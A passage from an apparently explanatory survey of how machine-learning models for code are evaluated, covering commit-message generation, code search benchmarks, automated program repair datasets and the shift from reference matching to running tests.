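Choosing detailed references helps a model that writes detailed messages, so the reversal alone doesn't show which model is better. But 16 professional developers also preferred GPT-3.5. Asked whether they would use a message for their own commit, they gave GPT-3.5 an average of 2.28 out of 3 and RACE 1.49. They judged only ten commits per language, with two developers for each, and did not rate the original messages alongside the models'.

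All the language models explained what had changed better than why. The reason for a change is often missing from the diff, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2018. In 6% of their test commits, the reference contained a word that appeared in neither the diff nor the training data. A model given only the diff of `max` can report that the comparison has changed direction, but not that a customer had complained about wrong totals.

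Wan, Zhao and Wu (2026) built a more recent dataset, *CommitSuite*, from 63,533 commits in 243 repositories that follow a common message format, in which a label such as "fix" or "feat" (for a new feature) comes first. They added descriptions of what each commit changed and why, written with a language model's help. They also used language models to evaluate messages and report close agreement with human judgements (a Cohen's kappa of 0.849, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But an evaluator given only the diff has no more evidence of why the programmer made the change than the model that wrote the message.

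## Why did code search models rank differently on mined pairs and on expert judgements?

The most likely reason is that a comment is a poor substitute for a search query, although the two tests also differed in other ways. In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained search models on functions paired with their comments. The most powerful model did best when the test queries were also comments, but a simpler model that mostly matches keywords did better when programmers rated the results for real web queries. Later benchmarks used more realistic queries or hid the names in the code, and some now check search results by running the code. The models of 2019 are long out of date, but researchers were still reporting CodeSearchNet scores in 2025.

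### How a search model ranks functions

A neural search model converts the query and every function into embeddings (lists of numbers). During training, it learns to give a function and its own comment similar embeddings, and unrelated functions and comments different ones. For each query, it returns the functions whose embeddings are closest to the query's.

Husain and colleagues compared several ways of computing embeddings. The simplest, a neural bag of words, learns one embedding per word and combines them without regard to order, so "convert int to string" and "convert string to int" get the same embedding. Self-attention, the mechanism behind Transformer models, represents each word in a way that depends on the words around it, so it can in principle distinguish the two queries.

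Two measures of ranking quality recur in this work. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) takes the position of the first right answer for each of Q queries and averages the inverses:

MRR = (1/Q) × Σ 1/rank

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) can use graded ratings and takes account of every result. It divides each rating by a discount that grows with the position i, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible order:

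DCG = Σ ratingᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

Suppose the query is the comment on the method `max`, "Returns the largest value in the array." Two models rank the same four functions, which a programmer has rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (exact match). The function `largest` does the same job as `max` in a different way.

| Position | Model A | Rating | Model B | Rating |
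|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `max` | 3 | `largest` | 3 |
| 2 | `min` | 0 | `max` | 3 |
| 3 | `indexOfMax` | 1 | `indexOfMax` | 1 |
| 4 | `largest` | 3 | `min` | 0 |

Model A's DCG is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 1/2 + 3/2.32 = 4.79. Model B's is 3/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 + 0/2.32 = 5.39, the highest possible, so model B's NDCG is 1 and model A's is 4.79/5.39 = 0.89. On mined pairs, the query is the comment on `max`, so only `max` counts as correct. Model A then has a reciprocal rank of 1 and model B only 0.5, although a programmer would prefer model B's list.

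### CodeSearchNet's two tests

Husain and colleagues at GitHub and Microsoft collected 6,452,446 functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby from GitHub projects that at least one other project used. Of these functions, 2,326,976 had documentation, and researchers also use the resulting function-documentation pairs for code summarisation.

The team kept only the first paragraph of each comment, to make it closer in length to a query. They dropped comments of fewer than three tokens and functions of fewer than three lines, along with test functions, constructors and standard methods such as `toString`. They also removed near-duplicates.

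The team acknowledged problems that these filters could not fix. The person who writes a function often writes its comment at the same time and uses the same words for both, but someone searching for the function can't know which words it uses. Some comments were out of date, and some were not in English. The team didn't know how many comments described their code accurately.

In the test on mined pairs, the query is a comment and the model has to find its function among 999 others.

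For the other test, the team chose 99 common Bing queries that had often led people to code. They merged the results of their own models with those of Elasticsearch, an ordinary keyword search engine, and picked ten candidate functions per query and language. Programmers then gave 4,026 ratings from 0 to 3. Where two or more people rated the same result, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47.

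The table shows the published averages. The convolutional network processes short runs of neighbouring tokens, and the recurrent network processes the tokens in order. The last column covers the whole corpus, including unrated functions.

| Model | MRR, mined pairs | NDCG, rated functions | NDCG, whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (Elasticsearch) | – | 0.337 | 0.205 |
| Bag of words | 0.617 | 0.574 | 0.340 |
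| Convolutional network | 0.621 | 0.404 | 0.165 |
| Recurrent network | 0.426 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Self-attention | 0.701 | 0.493 | 0.240 |
| Self-attention for text, bag of words for code | 0.651 | 0.566 | 0.333 |

The self-attention model ranked first on mined pairs, but the bag-of-words model ranked first on the expert ratings. Keyword search beat two of the five neural models on the whole corpus, even though it needed no training.

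Self-attention's lead on mined pairs was probably smaller than it appears in the table. Its published average of 0.701 is higher than its score in any single language, so it can't be an average of those six scores. The unweighted mean of those scores is 0.563, compared with 0.518 for the bag of words. The bag of words scored higher on JavaScript and Ruby, the two languages with the fewest documented functions.

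### Was documentation the problem?

Husain and colleagues concluded that documentation was a poor match for the real task. A model with more capacity can learn more about how programmers phrase comments, but that doesn't help with a query from someone who has never seen the code. Keyword matching still works, because searchers and programmers share at least some terms.

The last row of the table supports this. When the team kept self-attention for the query but used a bag of words for the code, MRR fell from 0.701 to 0.651 while NDCG on the rated functions rose from 0.493 to 0.566. The bag of words also beat self-attention in all six languages on both versions of NDCG.

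All six languages used the same 99 queries, however, so their results are not independent confirmations. Go had only 166 ratings, fewer than two per query. Python had about half of all the ratings, and its bag-of-words model led by only 0.582 to 0.560 on the rated functions, although the lead was larger on the whole corpus (0.448 to 0.367).

The choice of candidates could also have affected the result. Several of the systems that suggested candidates rely heavily on matching words, and functions that they all suggested may have taken more of the ten places. Both models at least contributed to the pool. Models developed later are at a clearer disadvantage, since they may find good functions that nobody rated.

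The tests differed in the functions searched as well as in the queries. On mined pairs, a model chose from 1,000 documented functions. For the expert queries, it searched the whole corpus, where almost two-thirds of the functions have no documentation.

Even the ranking on mined pairs changed between tests. *Bridging Pre-trained Models and Downstream Tasks for Source Code Understanding* (2021) lists much lower MRR scores than the original test for the same kinds of model on CodeSearchNet: 0.171 for the bag of words, 0.304 for the recurrent network and 0.404 for self-attention. The recurrent network, last in the original test, is well ahead of the bag of words here. One likely reason for the lower scores is a larger pool of candidates. *Improving Code Search with Hard Negative Sampling Based on Fine-tuning* (2023) lists candidate pools ranging from 4,360 functions for Ruby to 52,660 for PHP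 in a later version of the dataset.

### Questions from Stack Overflow and queries from Bing

Researchers had already tried using questions instead of comments. StaQC and CoNaLa, both from 2018, pair Stack Overflow questions with code from the answers. For each dataset, people checked a small set of pairs, and a model trained on that set automatically collected a much larger one. *CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports 8,500 checked pairs and 268,000 automatically collected pairs for StaQC, and 2,900 and 598,200 for CoNaLa.

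A Stack Overflow question is usually more detailed than a search engine query, so Huang and colleagues took their queries from Bing's logs. They kept queries containing the word "python" and used more than 100 keywords to remove those that a function couldn't answer. A query containing "difference", for example, probably asks for an explanation. The remaining queries averaged fewer than seven words.

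The team used CodeBERT, a Transformer trained on code and comments, to find a candidate answer for each query. They trained it further on StaQC, then used it to pick the documented Python function from CodeSearchNet that was most similar to the query. More than 100 people judged whether the functions answered the queries, with at least three judgements per pair. The team then removed pairs with poor agreement, leaving 20,604 pairs that covered 6,267 different functions. Agreement on these averaged 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

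Huang and colleagues tested search on 500 queries with correct answers. CodeBERT had an MRR of 0.513 after training on CodeSearchNet alone, and further training on the real queries in CoSQA raised it to 0.544. A training method that used the other functions in each batch as extra wrong answers and added reworded queries gave a larger gain, raising the MRR to 0.647.

CoSQA also kept comments, so the model could read each function's documentation. Removing the documentation lowered MRR from 0.647 to 0.585, slightly more than removing the function body did (0.591). With only the documentation, the model still scored 0.529. Its full score of 0.647 is therefore weaker evidence of how well it would find the undocumented functions that make up most of CodeSearchNet.

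The labels also contain errors. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that studied commit messages) cite an estimate that about 51% of CoSQA's pairs don't match. That figure is hard to interpret because CoSQA deliberately includes pairs that its annotators marked as wrong. Xue and colleagues' own check is more informative because it covered test pairs, which are all supposed to match. Of the 80 they examined, 37.5% were clearly wrong and another 22.5% were weak matches. One query about converting seconds to a time was paired with a function that does the reverse. Husain and colleagues saw the same mistake in 2019, when a search for "convert int to string" returned `stringToInt`.

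Another weakness of CoSQA's search test is that it recognises only one right answer per query, which Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed in *CoSQA+*. In their survey of 200 Python programmers, respondents said that 63.2% of their searches commonly turned up several suitable pieces of code. The team selected 20 candidates for each CoSQA query, 412,080 pairs in all, and had language-model agents write and run tests to decide which pairs matched. On 1,000 pairs that experts had checked with their own tests, the agents were right 93.9% of the time, more often than Python experts who judged the code without running it.

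### AdvTest: the same code without its names

For AdvTest, one of the CodeXGLUE datasets, Lu and colleagues kept comments as queries but replaced the names in the Python test functions so that a model couldn't simply match words. For example, `max` would become `func`, and `values` and `best` would become `arg0` and `arg1`.

Renaming alone cut CodeBERT's MRR on Python from 0.869 to 0.507. AdvTest also expands the search from 1,000 functions to all 19,210 in the test set. CodeBERT scored 0.272 there, so part of the total drop comes from the larger search.

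AdvTest shows how much a model depends on names, but it is not a more realistic search test. Programmers choose names to tell others what the code does, and a good search tool should use them.

*UniXcoder* (2022) reports MRR for the same models on all three datasets, after training them for the task.

| Model | CodeSearchNet, filtered | CoSQA | AdvTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.183 |
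| PLBART | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.347 |
| CodeBERT | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0.272 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.713 | 0.684 | 0.352 |
| CodeT5 | 0.715 | 0.678 | 0.393 |
| UniXcoder | 0.744 | 0.701 | 0.413 |

The 2019 reversal did not recur here. The models rank almost the same on CoSQA as on the mined pairs; only GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 change places, by small margins. The order changes a little more on AdvTest, where CodeBERT falls well behind PLBART. However, all six models are Transformers, so the table does not include a simple keyword matcher that might have overtaken them.

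Training on suitable queries probably matters too. *Are Decoder-Only Large Language Models the Silver Bullet for Code Search?* (2024) tested UniXcoder on CodeSearchNet and CoSQA+ without training it on either dataset's search task. Its MRR was 0.706 on CodeSearchNet, whose pairs it had seen in its earlier training, but 0.211 on CoSQA+. The paper attributes the drop to differences in query style. This fits Husain and colleagues' explanation, although the two tests also differ in their candidates and labels.

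### CoIR: ten datasets in one score

By 2024, companies were selling general-purpose embedding models, and a single dataset of Python functions was a narrow test for them. *CoIR* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combined ten datasets, including CoSQA and CodeSearchNet, and scored ten search methods by NDCG over the first ten results. Keyword search now came last, averaging 0.298, while the best model, Voyage-Code-002, averaged 0.563.

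The ranking again depended on the dataset. Voyage-Code-002 was first on CodeSearchNet with 0.818 but fifth on CoSQA with 0.298, behind three much smaller models for ordinary text. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because CoIR reverses the usual CodeSearchNet task and gives the model a function to match to its comment. On CoSQA, the top six models scored within 0.04 of each other on 500 queries, many with doubtful labels. CoIR's version also has about 21,000 candidates, but CoSQA contains only 6,267 different functions, so many functions seem to appear several times, with only one copy counted as correct.

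Most models score much higher on CodeSearchNet than on CoIR as a whole. Li and colleagues argue that this is because the models have overfitted to CodeSearchNet, learning its peculiarities instead of a general skill. Overfitting is plausible after five years of public use, but the models would also score higher on CodeSearchNet if it were easier.

Xue and colleagues found further faults when they audited CoIR. Three of the ten datasets hardly test code search. In one, the query is the first part of a function, cut off at a random character, and the answer is the rest. Every query in CoIR also has exactly one right answer, with no graded ratings, so NDCG depends only on the position of that answer, much as MRR does.

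### Code search benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

The older datasets are still used. *GNN-Coder* (2025), which presents a new search model, reports MRR on both CodeSearchNet and CoSQA. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead run the result to check whether it is right.

Xue and colleagues built the CoREB benchmark from 342 recent programming-contest problems. Two language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, and only solutions that passed every test count as right answers. None of the 11 embedding models the team tested was best at all three tasks: finding code from a description, finding a description from code, and finding equivalent code in another language.

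CoREB also measures how often models rank failing code above working code, using searches from a description in which the first ten results included both a correct and a failing solution to the problem. Each model ranked a failing solution above all the correct ones in more than 55% of these searches. About 70% of the solutions in the collection had failed, so this may not be far from chance.

Xue and colleagues also found that with short search queries, every model's NDCG fell to between 0.000 and 0.015, about what a random ordering would score. They describe this as an unsolved problem. But the queries averaged 19 tokens and could be quite specific, and the same models scored around 0.5 on longer descriptions of the same problems, so a fault in the labels seems at least as likely as a complete failure of all 11 models.

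*ExecRetrieval* (2026) also scores results by running them. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 always had a working function among its first ten results, but its first result worked only 33.1% of the time. An older Gemini model did slightly worse on the first result (32.9%), but it had a working function among its first three results more often (88.9% of the time, compared with 82.3%). Which model is better therefore depends on whether someone will look past the first result.

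Coding agents increasingly use code search to find the right part of a repository. *CORE-Bench* (2026) tests this by giving a model a description of a software issue and asking for the code that needs to change. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general embedding model, scored 20.3 out of 100 on this task, compared with 71.7 on the benchmark's code understanding tasks. A high score on matching descriptions to functions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can find the code that needs to change to resolve an issue.

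*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) has 427 search examples for agents, and 82 of them have no right answer in the repository. MRR and NDCG can't reward a system for returning nothing in such cases, because both require at least one right answer.

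## How has automatic bug repair been tested, from Defects4J to mined bug fixes?

Researchers were running repaired programs against tests about a decade before HumanEval did the same for generated code. When neural models arrived, many researchers turned to large collections of mined fixes and checked whether the model's repair matched the programmer's. Part of the field therefore moved from running code to comparing text, the opposite of what happened in code generation. *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (2023) traces the practice of running the program to software engineering and the use of metrics such as BLEU to natural language processing.

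Running tests can accept a wrong repair, and comparing a repair with the programmer's can reject a correct one. The repair tools from before 2025 are mostly out of date, but several of the datasets are still in use.

### Tests as instructions and as marking scheme

Research on automatic repair took off in 2009, when several tools first worked on real programs, according to *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues). Many of these tools use a method called generate-and-validate. They produce many candidate changes to the code, called patches, run the program's tests on each, and keep one that passes them all. At least one test fails on the original program because of the bug, and the others check behaviour that should stay the same.

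The same tests thus define the tool's task and determine whether it has succeeded, whereas an ordinary test set stays hidden until scoring.

### How a Defects4J entry is built

René Just and colleagues created Defects4J in 2014 for research on software testing, and repair researchers adopted it soon afterwards.

1. A script finds a commit that changes source code and that the developers have linked to a bug report. The code after this commit is the fixed version.
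2. The script runs the project's own tests on the fixed version and removes any that fail.
3. It runs the remaining tests on the code with the bug. At least one has to fail because of the bug.
4. A person reads the change and removes anything unrelated to the bug, such as a new feature. Putting only the bug back into the fixed version gives a faulty version that differs from it by the fix alone.

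If `max` has `<` in place of `>`, the test that exposes the bug could use the array 3, 9, 4, for which the method returns 3 instead of 9.

The first release of Defects4J had 357 bugs and 20,109 tests. On the dataset's GitHub page, Just and colleagues list 854 bugs from 17 projects in version 3.0.1. They have retired another ten because the bugs no longer appear under newer versions of Java. Unlike a file of mined text, a benchmark that runs code needs this kind of upkeep.

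*Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes an early repair experiment on Defects4J, in which three tools together patched 47 of 224 bugs. The experiment excluded the other 133 bugs, more than a third of the dataset, which all came from the Closure Compiler. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), the journal version, explains that the Closure Compiler's tests used unconventional scripts that the experiment's software could not run.

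Three other executable datasets appear often in this research. Le Goues and colleagues created ManyBugs and IntroClass, and *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019) describes QuixBugs.

| Dataset | Bugs | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| ManyBugs | 185 | nine large open-source C programs |
| IntroClass | 998 | students' answers to six small C assignments |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 40 short algorithms in Java and Python, each with a one-line bug |

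IntroClass has two separately developed sets of tests for each assignment. A researcher can give a repair tool one set and use the other to check its patches.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch is plausible if it passes all the available tests, and correct if it really fixes the bug. To see the difference, suppose a version of `max` has to find the highest reading from a sensor. Readings are never negative, and the method should ignore any above 1000 because they are errors. The programmer has typed 100 instead:

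```java
int max(int[] readings) {
    int best = 0;
    for (int r : readings) {
        if (r > 100) continue;   // should be 1000
        if (r > best) best = r;
    }
    return best;
}
```

The `continue` statement skips to the next reading. The correct patch changes 100 to 1000, but a repair tool can instead delete the whole line.

| Readings | Right answer | Faulty method | Line deleted | In the test suite? |
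|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | yes |
| 50, 120, 80 | 120 | 80 | 120 | yes |
| 50, 5000, 80 | 80 | 80 | 5000 | no |

The deletion passes both tests, so it is plausible. But it is wrong, and it breaks the third case, which the faulty method handled correctly.

Real tools often did this. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published patches of three tools for C programs. The best known was GenProg, whose developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. The table counts bugs with at least one patch of each kind.

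| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as repaired | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the drop from 55 to 18 came from faulty test scripts. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was right. For PHP, a programming language, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's software ran that script with the patched copy of PHP. A patch could therefore be accepted because it crashed the test script.

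The number fell from 18 to 2 because the tests covered too little. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting code or making a function stop early. Often one test triggered a check by mistake, as the reading of 120 does above, and no test would fail without it. One libtiff patch removed a faulty check for oversized numbers, which brought back a known security hole. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

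Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. On the same 105 bugs, it found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other tools. GenProg's much more elaborate search apparently gave it no advantage over Kali on this benchmark.

Qi and colleagues supplied a failing test for each patch they called wrong, so their judgments did not rest on opinion alone. They then corrected the test scripts, added the new tests and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests for those it produced none. Better tests made the score more accurate but did not help GenProg find correct patches. Another fault in the benchmark, which no test could fix, was that 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did.

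These three tools did very badly, but the result didn't rule out test-based repair in general. A later tool, Prophet, learned from programmers' past fixes which patches were likely to be right, and it correctly repaired 14 of the 105 bugs.

The baseline results for ManyBugs, which grew out of the same 105 bugs, call for similar caution. Le Goues and colleagues report that GenProg repaired 90 of the 185 bugs, but they counted a bug as repaired if a patch passed the tests. Of the 90 repairs, 71 were in libtiff and PHP. Qi and colleagues noted that, when they submitted their paper, the ManyBugs scripts for libtiff still did not check the output, and those for PHP still used the patched copy of PHP to run the tests.

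Before 2015, researchers seldom asked whether patches were correct, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020). Many have since checked plausible patches by hand and reported how many are correct. Others have generated extra tests or trained models to predict correctness. Manual checking is slow, which is another reason executable repair benchmarks have stayed small.

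The tests in Defects4J are also known to be weak, according to *Can defects be fixed with weak test suites?* (2017), which notes that a Java version of GenProg produced many incorrect patches on the dataset. Heavy use of Defects4J may have shaped the tools. The *Empirical Review* ran 11 Java repair tools on 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks and found that the tools overfitted Defects4J.

### From hundreds of bugs to a hundred thousand fixes

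Neural models needed far more examples than these datasets contained. DeepFix, from 2017, used C programs that students wrote in an introductory course. *FixEval* (Haque, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) gives its size as 6,971 programs across 93 tasks. DeepFix covers only errors that stop a program from compiling, and has no tests.

Compilation is easy to check automatically, but it is a weak sign of a good repair. If a student misspells `best` in the line that updates it, deleting the line makes the program compile, but `max` then returns the first number in the array. Most faulty programs also compile before any repair. In Haque and colleagues' own dataset of contest submissions, about 90% of the faulty Java programs and 97% of the faulty Python programs compiled.

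In *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild*, Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) mined real fixes from GitHub. They searched for commits whose messages contained "fix" or "solve" together with a word such as "bug" or "error", and found about 10 million. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 384 commits and judged that 97.6% were bug fixes. From the commits that changed no more than five Java files, the team extracted about 2.3 million pairs of methods, each pair showing a method before and after a fix.

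To keep the vocabulary small, they replaced most names and values with numbered placeholders. The faulty line in the original `max` would become something like `if (VAR_3 < VAR_2) VAR_2 = VAR_3;`. The model repairs this version, and a script then puts the names back. The script can't restore a name that didn't occur in the faulty method, so the team dropped fixes that introduced new names, unless those names were among 272 very common ones such as `size`. They also dropped methods longer than 100 tokens.

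Filtering left 58,350 small methods (up to 50 tokens) and 65,455 medium ones (51 to 100 tokens), together about 5% of the bug-fix pairs. CodeXGLUE includes them as Bugs2Fix. The filters favour short, self-contained fixes, which are probably easier than the average bug.

Tufano and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if it was identical to the programmer's, with the placeholders still in place. They allowed the model up to 50 attempts, and one match was enough. They also tested the model on methods from CodRep, a separate collection of fixes.

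| Test methods | One attempt | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 9.22% | 50.16% |
| Medium | 3.22% | 28.55% |
| Small, from CodRep | 2.14% | 26.66% |

The 50% figure holds in practice only if someone can recognise the right patch among 50. Tufano and colleagues acknowledged that a user would still have to run tests to choose one. They did not compile any of the patches, because that would have meant downloading and building thousands of projects.

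### What exact match rejects

As with completed lines of code, exact match rejects correct repairs that the programmer happened to write differently. A clear case comes from *SequenceR* (2019), which presents a neural model for one-line fixes. For a bug in a mathematics library, the programmer wrote the first line below and the model wrote the second:

```java
return getPct((Comparable<?>) v);
return getPct(((Comparable<?>)(v)));
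```

The extra brackets change nothing, but the two lines don't match.

Researchers had a good reason to use a rule as strict as exact match, because BLEU gives high scores to unrepaired code. Haque and colleagues found that faulty Java programs scored 80.3 on BLEU when submitted unchanged, while the output of CodeT5, a model trained to repair them, scored 62.3. Exact match gives the unchanged programs zero, which is why *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (2023) uses it as its main metric.

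### The same models on both kinds of test

*SequenceR* tested one model on both mined fixes and Defects4J. The researchers trained it on 35,578 mined fixes, about 100 times the number of bugs in the first release of Defects4J. They tested it on another 4,711 mined fixes and on the 75 Defects4J bugs that programmers had fixed by replacing one line. They told the model which line was faulty and gave it 50 attempts at each bug.

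| | Mined fixes | Defects4J, one-line bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 4,711 | 75 |
| Identical to the programmer's fix | 950 (20.2%) | – |
| Passed all tests | – | 19 (25.3%) |
| Judged correct by hand | – | 14 (18.7%) |

The similar success rates of 20.2% and 18.7% measure different things. For instance, the match with the brackets counts only in the second column. The mined score has a margin of error of about one percentage point, compared with nine for Defects4J. The mined score is probably slightly too high, because the team used the same test fixes to choose the best of several training runs.

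The two tests support different conclusions about progress. On short methods from the mined set, SequenceR matched 30.8% of the fixes, a large advance over the 14.1% matched by Tufano and colleagues' model. On the 75 Defects4J bugs, SequenceR made 14 correct repairs, fewer than the 17, 19 and 22 reported for three earlier tools with hand-written repair rules. Those tools also had to find the faulty line themselves, while SequenceR was given it. A standard tool for locating bugs found the right line for only nine of SequenceR's 14 repairs.

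With only 75 bugs, the gap between 14 and 17 could easily be chance, and the designers of the older tools may have tuned them to Defects4J. Still, the comparison on the larger, mined test set was precise but covered only two neural models and left out their strongest rivals. A reader who saw only those results would not have learned that the older approach was competitive.

*FixEval* compares the scoring rules more directly. Haque and colleagues paired rejected submissions to programming contests with the same person's accepted solution, and collected the contests' tests, about 25 per problem. These are the results for Java:

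| | BLEU | Exact match | Passes all tests, one attempt | Passes all tests, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty program unchanged | 80.28 | 0% | 0% | – |
| PLBART | 58.49 | 0.45% | 7.51% | 24.14% |
| CodeT5 | 62.31 | 2.96% | 8.65% | 24.44% |

CodeT5 scored more than six times as high as PLBART on exact match, but the two scored nearly the same when their repairs were run against tests. Exact match also missed most of the working repairs, especially PLBART's.

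Telling CodeT5 why a program had been rejected, for example because it was too slow, lowered its exact match to 2.45% but raised its one-attempt pass rate to 10.94%. A researcher using only exact match would have concluded that the extra information made the model's repairs worse.

The pass rates come from about 560 of the test set's roughly 43,000 Java examples. Haque and colleagues ran tests on only two examples per problem because running them all would have taken too much time and memory. With a sample this small, the small differences in pass rate could be chance, but not the large differences between the two models' exact match rates and their pass rates.

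They also tried giving partial credit based on the share of tests passed. The unchanged faulty programs scored 38% and CodeT5's repairs scored 41%, so this measure hardly distinguished attempted repairs from no repair.

Other researchers using neural models returned to executable benchmarks. *Neural Program Repair with Execution-based Backpropagation* (2021) introduced RewardRepair, which correctly repaired 45 of 120 bugs from an older version of Defects4J and 45 of 257 from a newer one. It also repaired 97 of 490 bugs in Bugs.jar, another Java collection, and 20 of 34 in QuixBugs. Its success rate ranged from 18% to 59% across the four sets of bugs.

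### Repair benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Defects4J is still the most widely used repair benchmark, according to *CausalRepair* (2026). *BoostAPR* (2026) used it along with QuixBugs and a set of 164 small Java problems into which the researchers had inserted bugs. Defects4J gives a model only failing tests. SWE-bench covers repairs to whole repositories and also describes each problem in words.

Papers don't always mean the same set of bugs by Defects4J version 2.0. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025) uses the name for 438 newly added bugs, while *BRIEF* (2026) uses it for all 835, including the older ones. If older bugs are easier for current models, as they were for RewardRepair, testing on all 835 gives a higher score.

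Text comparison is also still used. *Adapting Knowledge Prompt Tuning for Enhanced Automated Program Repair* (2025) scores repairs by exact match, CodeBLEU and whether the syntax tree matches that of the programmer's fix. The syntax-tree check would accept some differences in layout, but not a different way of fixing the bug.

Because models may have seen the Defects4J fixes in training, researchers now often also test on newer bugs. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* used two sets, of 44 and 29 bugs, that were fixed after two models' training cut-off dates. *CausalRepair* used GitBug-Java, which has 199 bugs from 2023, and repaired 73 of the 132 that involved a single function.

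*BRIEF* tested two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-6-Luna. It found 41 Java bugs newer than DeepSeek-V3.2, but no benchmark of Java bugs newer than GPT-6-Luna existed yet.

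## How did running the code replace comparing it with a reference?

Between about 2019 and 2021, researchers studying code generation began to build datasets with tests for every problem, and switched from comparing code with a reference to running it. A working program can pass the tests even if it looks nothing like the reference answer, whereas it would score poorly on BLEU and fail exact match. The early tests missed some incorrect programs, and GPT-4's score fell by 12 points when researchers added many more tests to HumanEval, the best known of these benchmarks. Researchers still score models by running their code.

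### Game cards and Java methods

In 2016, Ling and colleagues used BLEU and exact match to score the code their system generated for Hearthstone cards. The system had a BLEU score of 65.6, but only three of its 66 test programs (4.5%) matched the reference exactly. Copying the program of the most similar training card scored almost as high on BLEU (62.5) but produced no exact matches. Much of the code must be nearly the same on every card, since even a random baseline scored 40.3.

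Ling and colleagues knew that correct code might not match the reference. One card lets a player draw cards until they hold as many as their opponent. The reference program calculates the difference and draws that number, but a loop that draws one card at a time would work too. They noted that researchers generating database queries had already solved this problem by running each query and checking the result. Card programs are harder to check this way because some effects depend on chance or on the state of the game.

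Later Hearthstone papers adjusted the metrics instead. *Abstract Syntax Networks for Code Generation and Semantic Parsing* added a score for syntax tree overlap, and *A Grammar-Based Structural CNN Decoder for Code Generation* (2018) reported a manually corrected accuracy figure.

Iyer, Konstas and colleagues introduced the much larger CONCODE dataset in *Mapping Language to Code in Programmatic Context* (2018). A model has to write a Java method from its comment and the names and types of the variables and methods in the same class. The team put each repository entirely in the training, validation or test set, and gave parameters and local variables standard names so that a model would not lose a match just by choosing a different name.

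| Model | Exact match | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the most similar example | 2.25% | 20.27 |
| Seq2Seq, a standard translation model | 3.20% | 23.51 |
| Seq2Prod, which follows Java's grammar | 6.65% | 21.29 |
| Iyer and colleagues' model | 8.60% | 22.11 |

Seq2Seq has the highest BLEU score but fewer than half as many exact matches as the last model, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the metric.

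The team also read 100 of their model's outputs on the validation set. They found 11 exact matches, two methods equivalent to the reference, 16 nearly right and 71 mostly or totally wrong. Exact match therefore missed only two of 13 correct methods. This mattered little while models could write only very simple methods correctly, but a correct longer program can differ from the reference in many more ways.

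### SPoC and APPS: tests from programming contests

For *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) collected 18,356 C++ programs that solve 677 contest problems, along with the contests' tests. They paid 59 people to describe the programs line by line in ordinary language, and a model had to turn these descriptions back into a working program.

Lines such as `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing, so Kulal and colleagues checked each of the model's lines by putting it into the reference program in place of the original and running the tests. By this standard, 84% to 87% of the lines were correct. But the programs averaged about 15 lines, and one wrong line can make a program fail. On new problems, only 17.8% of the programs built from the model's first choice for each line passed.

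The system could also try other combinations of lines. It ran each attempt on a few public tests and submitted one final program, which also had to pass hidden tests. With 100 attempts, the success rate across all the test data rose from about 25% to 44.7%.

In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gave models problems without line-by-line descriptions of the solution, so the models had to work out the method themselves. The best model they tested, GPT-Neo, solved 1.1% of the test problems and none at the hardest of the three levels. On average it passed 10.2% of a problem's tests, but that figure includes tests passed by programs that failed others.

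Some APPS problems had only two tests, which a program that prints "YES" or "NO" can easily pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the 12 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had passed and found that eight of the solutions were wrong. Of six passes on three-test problems, one was wrong. The researchers put the error rate below 1% by dividing the eight errors by all of the nearly 900 two-test problems, almost all of which GPT-Neo had failed. GPT-Neo solved only about 56 of the 5,000 test problems, so if the check covered the same programs, the nine errors mean that about one in six of its successes was false.

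Scores on APPS rose quickly. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a GPT-4 system from 2023 that solved 71.1% of the introductory problems and 23.3% of the hardest ones.

### MBPP and HumanEval: problems written by hand

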